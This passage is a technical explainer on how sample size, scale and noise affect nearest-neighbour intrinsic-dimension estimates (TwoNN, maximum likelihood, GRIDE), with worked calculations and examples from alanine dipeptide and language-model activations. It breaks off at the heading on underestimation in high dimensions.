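# How sample size, scale and noise change nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension

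## What the intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is

The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of independent directions in which its points vary. It can be much smaller than the number of coordinates used to record each point. For example, a table of a satellite's positions on a fixed orbit has three columns, but a single number, the angle along the orbit, determines all three, so the intrinsic dimension is one. Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension in image analysis, molecular simulation and, more recently, the study of neural networks.

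Most estimates of intrinsic dimension for neural networks use the distances between neighbouring points, so they depend on the number of points sampled as well as on the network. In *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, Capelli (2026) warns against treating an estimate from one sample size as the dimension of the system.

### From activations to a point cloud

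A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, write the work of layer l as

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the vector that enters the layer. The term a(l) comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other positions in the text, and m(l) comes from a small network that processes each position on its own. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. The number of its coordinates is the ambient dimension, D. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the three language models that Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, examined, D is 4,096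 at every layer.

Many activations collected from one layer form a cloud of N points in D-dimensional space. The researcher chooses what counts as one point. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts of Wikipedia text through each model and kept the activation of each prompt's last token. In these models the activation at a given position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so only the last token's activation can carry information from the whole prompt. Zhang and colleagues instead had the model write solutions to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and took one point for each token it generated. A third option is to pool activations, for instance by averaging them over all tokens of an answer, so that each answer supplies one point.

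These clouds capture different kinds of variation. Last tokens from many prompts vary because the texts differ, while tokens from one answer vary because the model's state changes as it generates text. Two consecutive tokens in an answer also share almost all of their preceding text, which violates the usual theory's assumption that points are drawn independently. Pooling removes the variation between tokens. The choice of cloud can affect even simple measurements. Viswanathan and colleagues compared tokens within one prompt and found that the average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) rose with depth in Llama. Schulte and Rügamer later compared different prompts and found that it hardly changed from layer to layer.

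### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one because a single angle locates every point on it, but a flat ring needs a plane to hold it, and a warped ring needs three or more dimensions. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) uses the term embedding dimension, or linear dimension, for the number of directions in which a shape extends in the surrounding space. Methods that find the best-fitting flat subspace, such as principal component analysis, measure something close to this linear dimension, so their estimates can be far higher than the intrinsic dimension when the data are curved.

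In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) compute three coordinates for each point from a single random number u: x = u cos u, y = u sin u and z = x² + y². The points lie on a rising spiral that no plane contains. Before noise is added, their intrinsic dimension is one because only u varies.

Mathematicians define dimension in several ways, some based on coverings of a set and others on distances or probabilities. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) states that the common definitions agree on a manifold, which is a smooth surface of any dimension. It also states that a finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension of its own, because one can always draw a sufficiently twisted curve through all of them and describe the set as one-dimensional. Only the space the points come from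 has an intrinsic dimension, and we have to estimate it from the sample.

### Pointwise dimension

Nearest-neighbour estimators rely on a definition that uses probability. Take a point x and a ball of radius r around it, and let P(r) be the probability that a new point from the same distribution lands in the ball. The pointwise dimension at x is

d(x) = limit of log P(r) / log r, as r shrinks to zero

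For points spread evenly along a line of length 1, a ball of radius r around an interior point covers a stretch of length 2r, so P(r) = 2r. The ratio log(2r) / log r is 0.85 at r = 0.01 and approaches 1 as r shrinks. For points spread evenly over a square of side 1, the ball covers a disc, so P(r) = πr² and the limit is 2. The limit is also 2 for a curved sheet, because a small enough patch of it is nearly flat. For small r, P(r) is approximately a constant times r², and the curvature adds only higher powers of r, which vanish faster.

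The pointwise dimension can vary across a data set. For a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge, *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) reports a local dimension of one for the main cables, two for the surface of the bridge, and three where the cables meet the columns. A single estimate for a whole cloud of activations averages over any such differences.

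### Why finite data give a dimension at some distance

Nobody can take the limit with a finite sample. As the ball shrinks around a data point it eventually holds no other point, and there is no growth left to measure. What one can measure is how fast the number of points grows at a radius where the ball still has some in it. The finite-scale dimension is this growth rate:

d(r) = d log P(r) / d log r

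where the two d's on the right are the usual signs for a derivative. A value of 2 means that a ball with a 1% larger radius holds about 2% more points. Constant factors drop out of the slope, so for the line above it equals exactly 1 at every radius that stays clear of the ends, while the plain ratio was still at 0.85.

For many shapes the dimension changes with the radius. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sheet of paper, which is three-dimensional at the scale of its molecules but two-dimensional as something to write on. For a sheet 0.1 mm thick and a ball centred at mid-thickness, the ball lies wholly inside the paper up to a radius of 0.05 mm, so its volume grows as r³ and the finite-scale dimension is 3. At larger radii the ball extends past both sides of the sheet. The volume of paper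 inside it is then π(r²t − t³/12), where t is the thickness, and the finite-scale dimension is 2r² / (r² − t²/12), which is 2.18 at a radius of 0.1 mm and 2.01 at 0.5 mm. Once the ball contains the entire sheet, the volume of paper inside it stops growing and the finite-scale dimension drops to zero.

Recanatesi and colleagues remark that folding the sheet leaves both dimensions unchanged, provided that distance is measured suitably. A ball defined by straight-line distance includes parts of both folds if it is wider than the gap between them. For their large-scale estimates, they avoided this by measuring distances along a network of neighbouring points, which follows the sheet around its bends.

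Noise in data acts much like the thickness of the paper. Points scattered slightly off a line look two-dimensional or more at small scales and one-dimensional at large scales. *A scale-based approach to finding effective dimensionality in manifold learning* (2007) states that data have a high-dimensional structure at scales below the noise level, and that a low-dimensional structure may become visible above it.

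### How the number of points sets the distance

A nearest-neighbour estimator has no dial for the radius. The spacing of the points fixes it, and the spacing depends on N. For a small ball in a d-dimensional space,

P(r) ≈ ρ ω r^d

where ρ is the density of probability near the point and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The expected number of points in the ball is N times P(r). The nearest neighbour typically sits where this number reaches about one, so Capelli sets N P(r) ≈ 1 and solves for r:

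r ≈ (1 / (N ρ ω))^(1/d), which is proportional to N^(−1/d)

A rougher argument gives the same exponent. *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution* divides a unit volume into N equal cells, each expected to hold one point. Each cell has volume 1/N, so its side is N^(−1/d), which is roughly the distance from one point to the next.

Halving the distance requires multiplying N by 2^d, which is 4 when d = 2 and 1,024 when d = 10. When d = 10, a researcher with 10,000 prompts would therefore need more than ten million. The values in the table come from the same formula.

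| Intrinsic dimension d | Factor by which N must grow to halve the distance | Distance left after a tenfold increase in N | Side of a cell with 10,000 points in a unit cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 4 | 32% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 32 | 63% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 79% | 0.40 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 89% | 0.63 |

As the last column shows, with 10,000 points in twenty dimensions, each point's cell is more than half as wide as the whole cube. The nearest neighbour is therefore far away relative to the size of the cube, and an estimate based on it describes the cloud at a coarse scale, even if the method is meant to be local.

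The distances to the first and tenth neighbours shrink in the same way as the number of points, N, grows. Percus and Martin (1998), in *Scaling universalities of kth-nearest neighbor distances on closed manifolds*, proved that for points spread uniformly over a flat closed surface, the expected distance to the k-th neighbour is a factor that depends on k times a factor that depends on N. As a rule of thumb, the k-th neighbour among N points is about as far away as the first neighbour among N/k points. A researcher can therefore examine a cloud at larger distances by using farther neighbours or discarding points. Examining it at smaller distances is harder, because a researcher who already uses the first neighbour needs more data.

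### The limiting dimension and the soft directions

The dimension of a data set can mean its limiting dimension, which is the value the estimate would approach as the number of points grew without limit and the distances between neighbours shrank to zero. It can also mean the number of directions in which the data vary appreciably.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) explain the difference with a simulated biomolecule in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, which introduced the TwoNN estimator. If nothing constrains the bond lengths, the limiting dimension is three times the number of atoms, and a sound estimator should return that number from infinitely many snapshots. They consider that number irrelevant in practice because atoms obstruct one another and most of the possible movements are tiny. For them, the useful figure is the much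 smaller number of "soft" directions in which the molecule can move significantly.

Capelli instead sought the limiting dimension for alanine dipeptide, a small molecule. Ten of its atoms have 30 coordinates in total. The distances among these atoms do not change when the whole molecule shifts or turns, which removes six directions and leaves 24. TwoNN's estimate from those distances was 7.6 with 100 snapshots and 15.6 with 200,000, and it was still rising. Capelli interprets the low values as counting only the directions that can be resolved at the sample's own scale, so they do not contradict the 24.

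They do not determine the number of soft directions either. For that, Facco and colleagues require the estimate to hold steady over a range of distances, which they call a plateau. Their example is a plane with slight noise in many other directions. The dimension is 2 at ten times the size of the noise and still 2 at a hundred times, so 2 is a meaningful answer. A curve that rises throughout, as Capelli's does, has no plateau and so does not give this number.

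The limiting dimension is an unpromising target for language models, if only because Schulte and Rügamer prove that it is zero for any representation computed from discrete tokens. Any informative estimate for a cloud of activations must therefore be made at a finite distance scale, and it needs to be reported with that scale, or at least with N and the choice of neighbours.

### Why researchers report the number for reasoning

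Researchers measure intrinsic dimension partly because of an older idea that networks learn and generalise well when they find low-dimensional structure in high-dimensional data. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) gives this idea as its reason for measuring the activations of models working on reasoning problems, and reports a dimension of about 20 to 25 regardless of subject or model size. Zhang and colleagues found that the dimension dips in the middle layers. They interpret the dip, together with results from other tests, as a sign that the model turns particular words into abstract rules in those layers.

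The intrinsic dimension might also serve as a check on reasoning that needs no benchmark, because anyone with access to a model's activations can compute it without marking any answers. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) build a diagnostic of this kind in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*. They report that the dimension falls quickly from the early layers to the deeper ones and often settles below ten. They also report that a low dimension does not reliably predict performance by itself, and their score combines it with two other quantities. Their figure of less than ten need not conflict with the 20 to 25 in *The Geometry of Thought*, because each estimate depends on the distances between neighbours in a different cloud of points.

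## How TwoNN, maximum likelihood and GRIDE compute an estimate

The probability in a small ball of radius r, ρωr^d, depends on two unknowns, the density ρ and the dimension d, which can't be estimated separately from one neighbour distance. TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator and GRIDE therefore use ratios of neighbour distances from the same point. Doubling the density divides every neighbour distance around that point by about 2^(1/d), so the ratios stay the same and only d remains to be estimated.

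### From shell volumes to the Pareto law

TwoNN uses the distances r1 and r2 from each point to its first and second neighbours. The ball of radius r1 around the point has no other point inside it, and neither does the shell between r1 and r2. Facco and colleagues start from the volumes of these two regions:

v1 = ω r1^d and v2 = ω (r2^d − r1^d)

Suppose the density is constant out to the second neighbour, and let λ = Nρ be the expected number of points per unit volume. If the points fall independently, a region of volume v is empty with probability e^(−λv). This Poisson approximation works well when the region holds a small share of the points. The volume v1 therefore exceeds v with probability e^(−λv), so it has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. The same reasoning applies beyond the first neighbour, so v2 has the same distribution and is independent of v1.

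Now take the ratio R = v2/v1. For a given v1, the shell volume exceeds t times v1 with probability e^(−λt·v1). Averaging over all values of v1 gives

P(R > t) = ∫ λ e^(−λv) e^(−λtv) dv = 1 / (1 + t)

and λ has cancelled. The constant ω cancels too, because R = (r2^d − r1^d) / r1^d = μ^d − 1, where μ = r2/r1 is the neighbour ratio. Since μ exceeds m exactly when R exceeds m^d − 1,

P(μ > m) = m^(−d), for m of at least 1

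This is a Pareto law with exponent d, and its density is d μ^(−d−1).

A shorter argument gives the same result. Given r2, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r2. It lies within r2/m of the centre with probability m^(−d), the smaller ball's share of the volume.

Under constant density, half of all ratios exceed 2^(1/d). This median is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.072 for d = 10, 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.028 for d = 25. The range of 20 to 25 in *The Geometry of Thought* therefore corresponds to a difference of less than 0.01 in the median ratio. Because the differences are so small, high dimensions are hard to tell apart, and small disturbances of the distances matter more.

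### Fitting a line through the origin

Let F(μ) be the proportion of ratios that are no larger than μ. The Pareto law says that 1 − F(μ) = μ^(−d), and taking logarithms (natural ones throughout) turns this into a straight line:

−log(1 − F(μ)) = d log μ

Facco and colleagues sort the N ratios μ and assign the i-th smallest the value F = i/N. They then plot y = −log(1 − F) against x = log μ and fit a least-squares line through the origin. The slope of this line, Σxy / Σx², is the estimate of the intrinsic dimension.

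Large ratios have the most influence on this slope, but there are few of them. Facco and colleagues tried the fit on three sets of 2,500 points. The slope was 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces were joined to remove the edges, and 2.01 for a Swiss roll, which is a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. It was only 6.05 for a 20-dimensional set with a Cauchy distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution in which some points lie very far from the rest.

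Facco and colleagues then discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios. The Cauchy estimate rose to 22.16, the Swiss roll stayed at 2.01 and the cube moved to 13.91. The cube's change is smaller than its statistical error of about 0.3 at this sample size. They used the 10% rule for all their later results and found that the estimate depended little on the exact fraction. The R package *intRinsic* (Denti, 2022), which includes TwoNN, lets the user choose the fraction.

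The retained ratios must keep the values of F that they had in the full list. If the user drops the top tenth and then re-ranks the remainder from 0 to 1, the fitted line becomes too steep. At least the largest ratio has to be dropped, because its F is 1, which makes log(1 − F) infinite.

### The likelihood form of TwoNN

One can also choose the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. Multiplying the Pareto densities of N independent ratios and taking the logarithm gives

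log-likelihood = N log d − (d + 1) Σ log μ

Setting its derivative to zero gives d = N / Σ log μ, which is one divided by the average log ratio. This makes sense because log μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The inverse of an average is too high on average, here by the factor N/(N − 1), so Denti and colleagues use the unbiased version

d = (N − 1) / Σ log μ

The estimate has variance d²/(N − 2), so its standard error is d/√(N − 2), or about 10% of d with 100 points and 1% with 10,000. For d = 20 and N = 1,000, the standard error is 0.63. Denti and colleagues also give an exact confidence interval and a Bayesian version. If the prior for d is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, the posterior is a gamma distribution with parameters a + N and b + Σ log μ.

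The 10% rule applies to the line fit, not to this formula. Removing the largest tenth of the ratios lowers the average log ratio to 74% of its correct value, so the formula would overestimate d by 34%.

Capelli measured a relative standard deviation of about 1.2/√N for the trimmed line fit on his molecular data, whereas the likelihood formula gives close to 1/√N. The difference may arise both because the trimmed fit makes less use of the largest ratios and because the molecular ratios were not perfectly independent.

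### Five ratios worked by hand

Suppose five points have neighbour ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. The table lists them in order with the quantities each calculation needs.

| Ratio μ | log μ | 1 / log μ | −log(1 − i/5), counting i from 1 | −log(1 − i/5), counting i from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.0198 | 50.5 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0.0488 | 20.5 | 0.511 | 0.223 |
| 1.08 | 0.0770 | 13.0 | 0.916 | 0.511 |
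| 1.10 | 0.0953 | 10.5 | 1.609 | 0.916 |
| 1.20 | 0.1823 | 5.5 | infinite | 1.609 |

The logarithms add up to 0.4232. The likelihood form gives 4 / 0.4232 = 9.45, with a standard error of 9.45 / √3 = 5.5.

With so few points, an interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate would include negative dimensions, so the exact interval is better. It relies on d Σ log μ following a gamma distribution with parameter N. For N = 5, 95% of that distribution lies between 1.62 and 10.24. Dividing both numbers by 0.4232 gives an interval for d from 3.8 to 24.2, whose upper limit is more than six times the lower. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, report an interval with the same ratio between its limits, 0.69 to 4.37, after thinning a cloud of 5,000 points to five (0.1%).

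The line fit gives a different estimate, 14.2. With F = i/5 and the largest ratio left out, the products xy sum to 0.2533 and the squares x² sum to 0.01778, so the slope is 0.2533/0.01778 = 14.2. If i starts from 0 instead, as in the last column, the same four ratios give a slope of 7.7.

### Software versions

Releases of scikit-dimension, a Python package for estimating intrinsic dimension, differ in this counting. Version 0.3.4, which Capelli used, counts from 0, and he reports that the current release counts from 1. He measured the effect by applying the fit to ratios drawn directly from the Pareto law, so that density, curvature and noise played no part. Counting from 0 gave a relative bias of about −1.45/N, and counting from 1 gave +1.83/N. The bias did not depend on d in the dimensions he checked (8, 12, 16 and 24).

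At N = 100 the two versions therefore differ by about 3.3%, or 0.8 for a dimension of 24. At N = 10,000 they differ by a negligible 0.03%. Even at N = 100, the statistical error of a single estimate is about 10%, which hides the bias. The bias becomes visible in averages over many small subsets, because averaging reduces the statistical error but not the bias. In Capelli's averages the bias was larger than the statistical uncertainty for every N up to 2,000, and he divided all his estimates by 1 − 1.45/N. A user of the newer release would have to divide by 1 + 1.83/N.

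### Maximum likelihood with k neighbours

TwoNN extracts one ratio from each point. The maximum-likelihood estimator is older and uses all of the first k neighbours. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, treat the points around x as a Poisson process of constant density. They first derive the estimate for a ball of fixed radius and then fix the number of neighbours instead, which is more convenient in practice:

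d_k(x) = (k − 1) / Σ log(r_k / r_j), with j running from 1 to k − 1

where r_j is the distance from x to its j-th neighbour. Given r_k, the k − 1 nearer neighbours are scattered evenly through the ball. Each of them lies within a fraction s of the radius with probability s^d, so each log(r_k / r_j), taken in no particular order, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The formula is again one divided by an average of such logarithms. For k = 2 the sum has a single term, log(r2/r1), and the local estimate is 1 / log μ.

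The estimate from a single point is rough. Levina and Bickel calculate that, with k − 2 in place of k − 1 in the numerator, the local estimate has mean d and variance d²/(k − 3). The standard error is therefore 24% of d at k = 20 and 71% at k = 5. Reporting one dimension for the whole cloud requires pooling the points.

### Two ways of pooling the points

Levina and Bickel average the local estimates over all points. They then average the results over a range of k, which they set at 10 to 20. With k − 1 in the numerator, this overestimates d. Write S for the sum of logarithms at one point. It follows a gamma distribution with parameters k − 1 and d, and the average of 1/S is d/(k − 2), so

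average of d_k(x) = d (k − 1) / (k − 2)

Averaging over more points does not help, because every local estimate has the same upward bias.

| k | Inflation | Average estimate when d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 40.0 |
| 5 | 33% | 26.7 |
| 10 | 12.5% | 22.5 |
| 20 | 5.6% | 21.1 |
| 50 | 2.1% | 20.4 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 20.2 |

At k = 2 the average is infinite because a single pair of nearly equal distances can dominate it. In the hand calculation, the five local estimates in the third column of the table average 20.0, and the ratio 1.02 supplies half of their total.

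Levina and Bickel note that dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 would remove the bias, but the choice makes no difference in their analysis, which lets k grow without limit. At their own settings of k = 10 to 20, using k − 1 raises the estimate by 8% on average. For 1,000 points on a two-dimensional Swiss roll, this alone would give an estimate of 2.16, and they report 2.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between samples. They also found that the estimate was unreasonably high for very small k and attributed this to the approximation failing there, but using k − 1 must account for at least part of the rise.

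MacKay and Ghahramani proposed a remedy in a 2005 comment on the paper: average the inverses of the local estimates and invert the result. The inverse of a local estimate is S/(k − 1), and its mean is exactly 1/d for every k. The pooled estimate is

d = N(k − 1) / ΣS

where the outer sum runs over the points. In the hand example this gives 5 / 0.4232 = 11.8 instead of 20.0. What remains is the small bias from inverting one grand average, and Denti and colleagues remove it by subtracting 1 from N(k − 1). They reach the same formula from a different direction, starting from the ratios of consecutive neighbour distances, and show that under ideal conditions its variance is d²/(N(k − 1) − 2). For k = 2 it is the likelihood form of TwoNN, and the hand example returns to 9.45.

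Keeping the plain average and replacing k − 1 by k − 2 also removes the bias, but gives a higher variance than MacKay and Ghahramani's version. If the points supply independent information, the variance is d²/(N(k − 3)), which is about twice as high at k = 5 and about 12% higher at k = 20.

A paper that reports "the MLE" may have used either rule. The R package Rdimtools has a separate function for each rule, both with a default range of k = 10 to 20 (You, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation with Poisson Process and Bias Correction*). The choice of rule makes little difference at k = 100, but at k = 5 it can change a dimension of 20 to almost 27.

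### GRIDE and neighbours of any order

A larger k lets the maximum-likelihood estimator include more distant neighbours, but its sum always includes the nearest distances too. GRIDE uses one ratio per point, as TwoNN does, but lets the researcher choose both neighbours. The ratio is μ = r_n2 / r_n1, where r_n1 and r_n2 are the distances from the point to its n1-th and n2-th nearest neighbours, and n1 is smaller than n2.

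Consider the proportion of the outer ball's volume that the inner ball fills, which is μ^(−d). The n2 − 1 neighbours inside the outer ball are scattered evenly through it. The proportion therefore behaves like the n1-th smallest of n2 − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a beta distribution. Rewriting that distribution in terms of μ gives the density that Denti and colleagues derive:

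f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(n2 − n1 − 1) / [ B(n2 − n1, n1) μ^((n2 − 1)d + 1) ], for μ above 1

Here B is the beta function, which for positive whole numbers is B(a, b) = (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!. The density of points again cancels out. For n1 = 1 and n2 = 2, the exponent on (μ^d − 1) is zero and B(1, 1) is 1, so the formula reduces to d μ^(−d−1), and TwoNN is GRIDE with orders 1 and 2. For any two consecutive orders, n1 and n1 + 1, the ratio follows a Pareto distribution with exponent n1·d.

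The usual choice is n1 = k and n2 = 2k, for which

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k − 1) / [ B(k, k) μ^((2k − 1)d + 1) ]

With these orders, the volume proportion μ^(−d) is symmetric around one half, so the median ratio is 2^(1/d) for every k. The proportion's standard deviation falls from 0.29 at k = 1 to 0.11 at k = 10 and 0.035 at k = 100, so each ratio gives more precise information about d.

Doubling the number of neighbours should double the volume, so (r_2k / r_k)^d is about 2. This gives a simpler estimator, with a local estimate of log 2 / log μ at each point. *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* pools these local estimates. In its test on two-dimensional points, the mean rose at small neighbourhood sizes, but the median held steady even at the smallest. The symmetry explains this result, because it makes the median of log 2 / log μ exactly d under constant density.

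GRIDE uses the whole distribution of the ratios, and this makes the calculation harder. Setting the derivative of its log-likelihood to zero gives

N/d + (n2 − n1 − 1) Σ [ μ^d log μ / (μ^d − 1) ] − (n2 − 1) Σ log μ = 0

When the two neighbour orders are consecutive, the middle term vanishes and the equation gives d directly. Otherwise d appears as an exponent inside a sum over all points. Denti and colleagues found no closed formula for this case, so they search for the maximum numerically. The search is short because d is the only unknown. Suppose the five ratios in the hand example had come from second and fourth neighbours. The left-hand side would then be +0.034 at d = 9.5 and −0.017 at d = 10, so the solution lies between the two, and a few more trials locate it at 9.8. The same ratios gave 11.8 when treated as coming from first and second neighbours, without the N − 1 correction, so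 interpreting them requires knowing the neighbour orders.

Facco and colleagues reach larger distances by decimation, which means running TwoNN on smaller random subsets. GRIDE keeps every point and uses farther neighbours instead. Doimo (2025) states in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* that this lowers the variance and that examining a range of scales takes half as much computation as with TwoNN. When Denti and colleagues thinned the 5,000-point cloud to five points, TwoNN's 95% interval widened from 0.165 to 3.7. GRIDE's interval was 0.121 wide with the 2nd and 4th neighbours, and 0.022 wide with the 100th and 200th.

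### Assumptions behind the error formulas

All these variances and intervals assume local homogeneity, meaning that the density is constant out to the farthest neighbour used. This is the second neighbour for TwoNN, the k-th for the maximum-likelihood estimator, and the 2k-th for GRIDE. With orders 100 and 200, the density must be constant over a ball containing 200 points, so the narrower interval requires a stricter assumption. The formulas also assume that d is the same throughout the cloud.

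They also treat the ratios of different points as independent. This is never quite true, even if the points themselves are independent. For example, two points that are each other's nearest neighbour share the same r1. The effect on TwoNN seems small. Denti and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the shared neighbours hardly changed the estimate. When Levina and Bickel tested their estimator on simulated Gaussian data, the standard deviation they calculated by assuming independence was 0.7 to 1.3 times the actual one.

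The balls around different points overlap more as k grows. This affects the maximum-likelihood estimator more than GRIDE, because it uses every distance up to the k-th while GRIDE uses two. Overlap still affects GRIDE, however. Denti and colleagues also ran it with orders 750 and 1,500 on their 5,000 points and report an interval only 0.002 wide. Each outer ball then holds 30% of the points, so the balls overlap heavily. The 5,000 ratios therefore carry far less information than 5,000 independent ones would, and the true uncertainty must be larger than the reported interval implies.

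Even a correctly computed interval describes only the variation between samples of the same size from the same source. On the full cloud of 5,000 points from a noisy spiral whose true dimension is 1, TwoNN estimated 2.99, with an interval from 2.91 to 3.08. The interval has the width the formula predicts for 5,000 points, but it excludes the true dimension because noise determines the distances to the nearest neighbours. Capelli's molecular estimates, which were still rising with N, also miss the limiting dimension by far more than their statistical error.

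## Choosing the number of samples

Adding points reduces both the random error and the systematic error of an estimate, but at very different rates. The random error, which confidence intervals describe, shrinks as 1/√N in any dimension, where N is the number of points. The systematic error is the gap between the average of estimates from N points and the limiting dimension. It arises because the density varies over the distance to the neighbours used, so it shrinks only as the neighbours get closer, which happens very slowly in high dimensions.

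### Why the systematic error shrinks as N^(−2/d)

Capelli derives this rate from the probability P(r) in a small ball. The formula ρωr^d is exact only for constant density in flat space. If the density changes smoothly, the density at a displacement u from the ball's centre is the density at the centre, plus a term linear in u, plus a term quadratic in u, and so on.

The linear term raises the density on one side of the centre and lowers it by the same amount on the other side. The ball contains both u and −u, so the two contributions cancel in the total. They cancel even where the density slopes steeply, because only the ball has to be symmetric. The quadratic term has the same sign at u and −u and does not cancel, which gives

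P(r) = ρ ω r^d (1 + c r² + terms in r⁴ and higher)

In flat space, c is the sum of the density's second derivatives in the d directions, divided by 2(d + 2)ρ. It is negative near a peak of the density and positive in a trough. Curvature of the space also contributes to c.

The finite-scale dimension is the slope of log P(r) against log r. The logarithm of the bracket is about cr², and its slope against log r is 2cr², so

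d(r) = d + 2cr² + terms in r⁴ and higher

TwoNN does not calculate this slope, but its neighbour ratios depend on the same P(r), so its error contains the same powers of r. The typical neighbour distance is proportional to N^(−1/d), and squaring it gives N^(−2/d). Averaged over all points, the expansion becomes

estimate from N points = d + C₂ N^(−2/d) + C₄ N^(−4/d) + …

The finite-scale dimension can be calculated exactly at the centre of a 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction. With 10,000 points, a ball around the centre needs a radius of 2.1 to hold one point on average. The finite-scale dimension at that radius is 16.1, and the quadratic formula gives 16.0. With ten million points, the radius falls to 1.4 and the dimension rises to 18.2, so a thousand times as many points remove only a little over half of the error. Elsewhere the correction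 has a different size and can have the opposite sign, and the coefficient C₂ averages over the whole distribution.

The cancellation fails near a boundary, because part of the ball is then empty. For points spread evenly along a line of length 1, a ball of radius r centred at a distance x < r from one end covers a length of x + r, so its finite-scale dimension is r/(x + r) instead of 1. Averaging over the whole line gives 1 − 0.61r. The error is linear in r, so it shrinks only as N^(−1/d). Capelli used this slower rate for points spread evenly in a five-dimensional cube. TwoNN gave 4.23 with 100 points and 4.85 with 100,000, and a fit with an N^(−1/5) term gave a limit of 5.04.

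The table shows by what factor N must grow to halve each error.

| Dimension d | Random error | Systematic error, smooth interior | Systematic error from boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 10 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 4 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 24 | 4 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |

As the sample grows, the systematic error shrinks faster than the random error in a smooth interior of fewer than four dimensions. In higher dimensions the systematic error shrinks more slowly than the random error, so it is usually the larger of the two in a large sample.

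### Alanine dipeptide

Capelli tested the expansion on alanine dipeptide because its limiting dimension, 24, is known. He ran ten independent 100-microsecond simulations with different random starting velocities and described every configuration by the 45 distances among the molecule's ten heavy atoms. For each N, he averaged the TwoNN estimates within each simulation and then averaged the ten results. The random errors in the table are for a single estimate and follow from his measured relative standard deviation of 1.2/√N.

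| Configurations N | TwoNN estimate | Random error of one estimate | Shortfall from 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 16.4 |
| 10,000 | 13.1 | 0.16 | 10.9 |
| 100,000 | 15.1 | 0.06 | 8.9 |
| 200,000 | 15.6 | 0.04 | 8.4 |

Increasing N 2,000-fold made the random error more than twenty times smaller but only halved the shortfall. This matches the N^(−2/d) term, which for d = 24 gives 2,000^(−1/12) = 0.53.

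Estimates for the same molecule from 10,000 and 100,000 configurations would differ by 2.0, more than ten times the random error of either. Capelli concludes that a difference between two estimates is meaningful only if both use the same number of samples.

### Extrapolating to unlimited data

The expansion can also be used to estimate the limit from samples far too small to reach it. Capelli fitted the molecular estimates with one, two and three correction terms, leaving the limiting dimension and all the coefficients free.

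| Correction terms | Fitted limit | Standard error from the fit | Reduced chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.81 | 0.02 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 23.47 | 0.09 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 25.30 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

All three limits are within 6% of 24, although no measured estimate exceeded 15.6. The reduced chi-square compares the misfit with the uncertainty of the data, and values far above 1 indicate a poor fit. Capelli uses it only to describe the misfit, because the estimates at different N share configurations and so are not independent.

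The fits' standard errors greatly understate the real uncertainty. The one-term fit's limit is 40 of its own standard errors from 24, and the two-term fit's is about six. The three-term fit follows the data most closely but gives a limit above the highest dimension the molecule's distances can have. The correction terms decay so slowly that, over the measured range, a higher limit with larger corrections looks almost the same as a lower limit with smaller ones. This also shows in the coefficients, where the N^(−4/d) term changes sign between the second and third fits. Capelli therefore takes the spread between the fits, 23.5 to 25.3, as the uncertainty. Anyone who extrapolates should report several fits, because a single fit can't show this spread.

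According to the one-term fit, TwoNN would need about 2 × 10^17 configurations to come within 1 of the limit, so collecting more data cannot replace extrapolation.

The expansion is valid only when the neighbours are close enough for the quadratic correction to be accurate, so it cannot be fitted to estimates at arbitrary N. According to Capelli, boundaries, singular points, disconnected pieces and non-smooth noise can change the corrections or even the limit. Uniform noise in all coordinates adds a term proportional to N^(2/d), which grows with the sample size. The molecule is a favourable case because its distribution is smooth and rounding the stored coordinates keeps the distances within the 24-dimensional space.

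A language model's activations have a limiting dimension of zero. If a fit gave a limit of 25, that would be the dimension of a hypothetical smooth distribution that resembles the data at the measured distances. The fit can still show how strongly the estimate depends on N within the measured range.

### Underestimation in high dimensions

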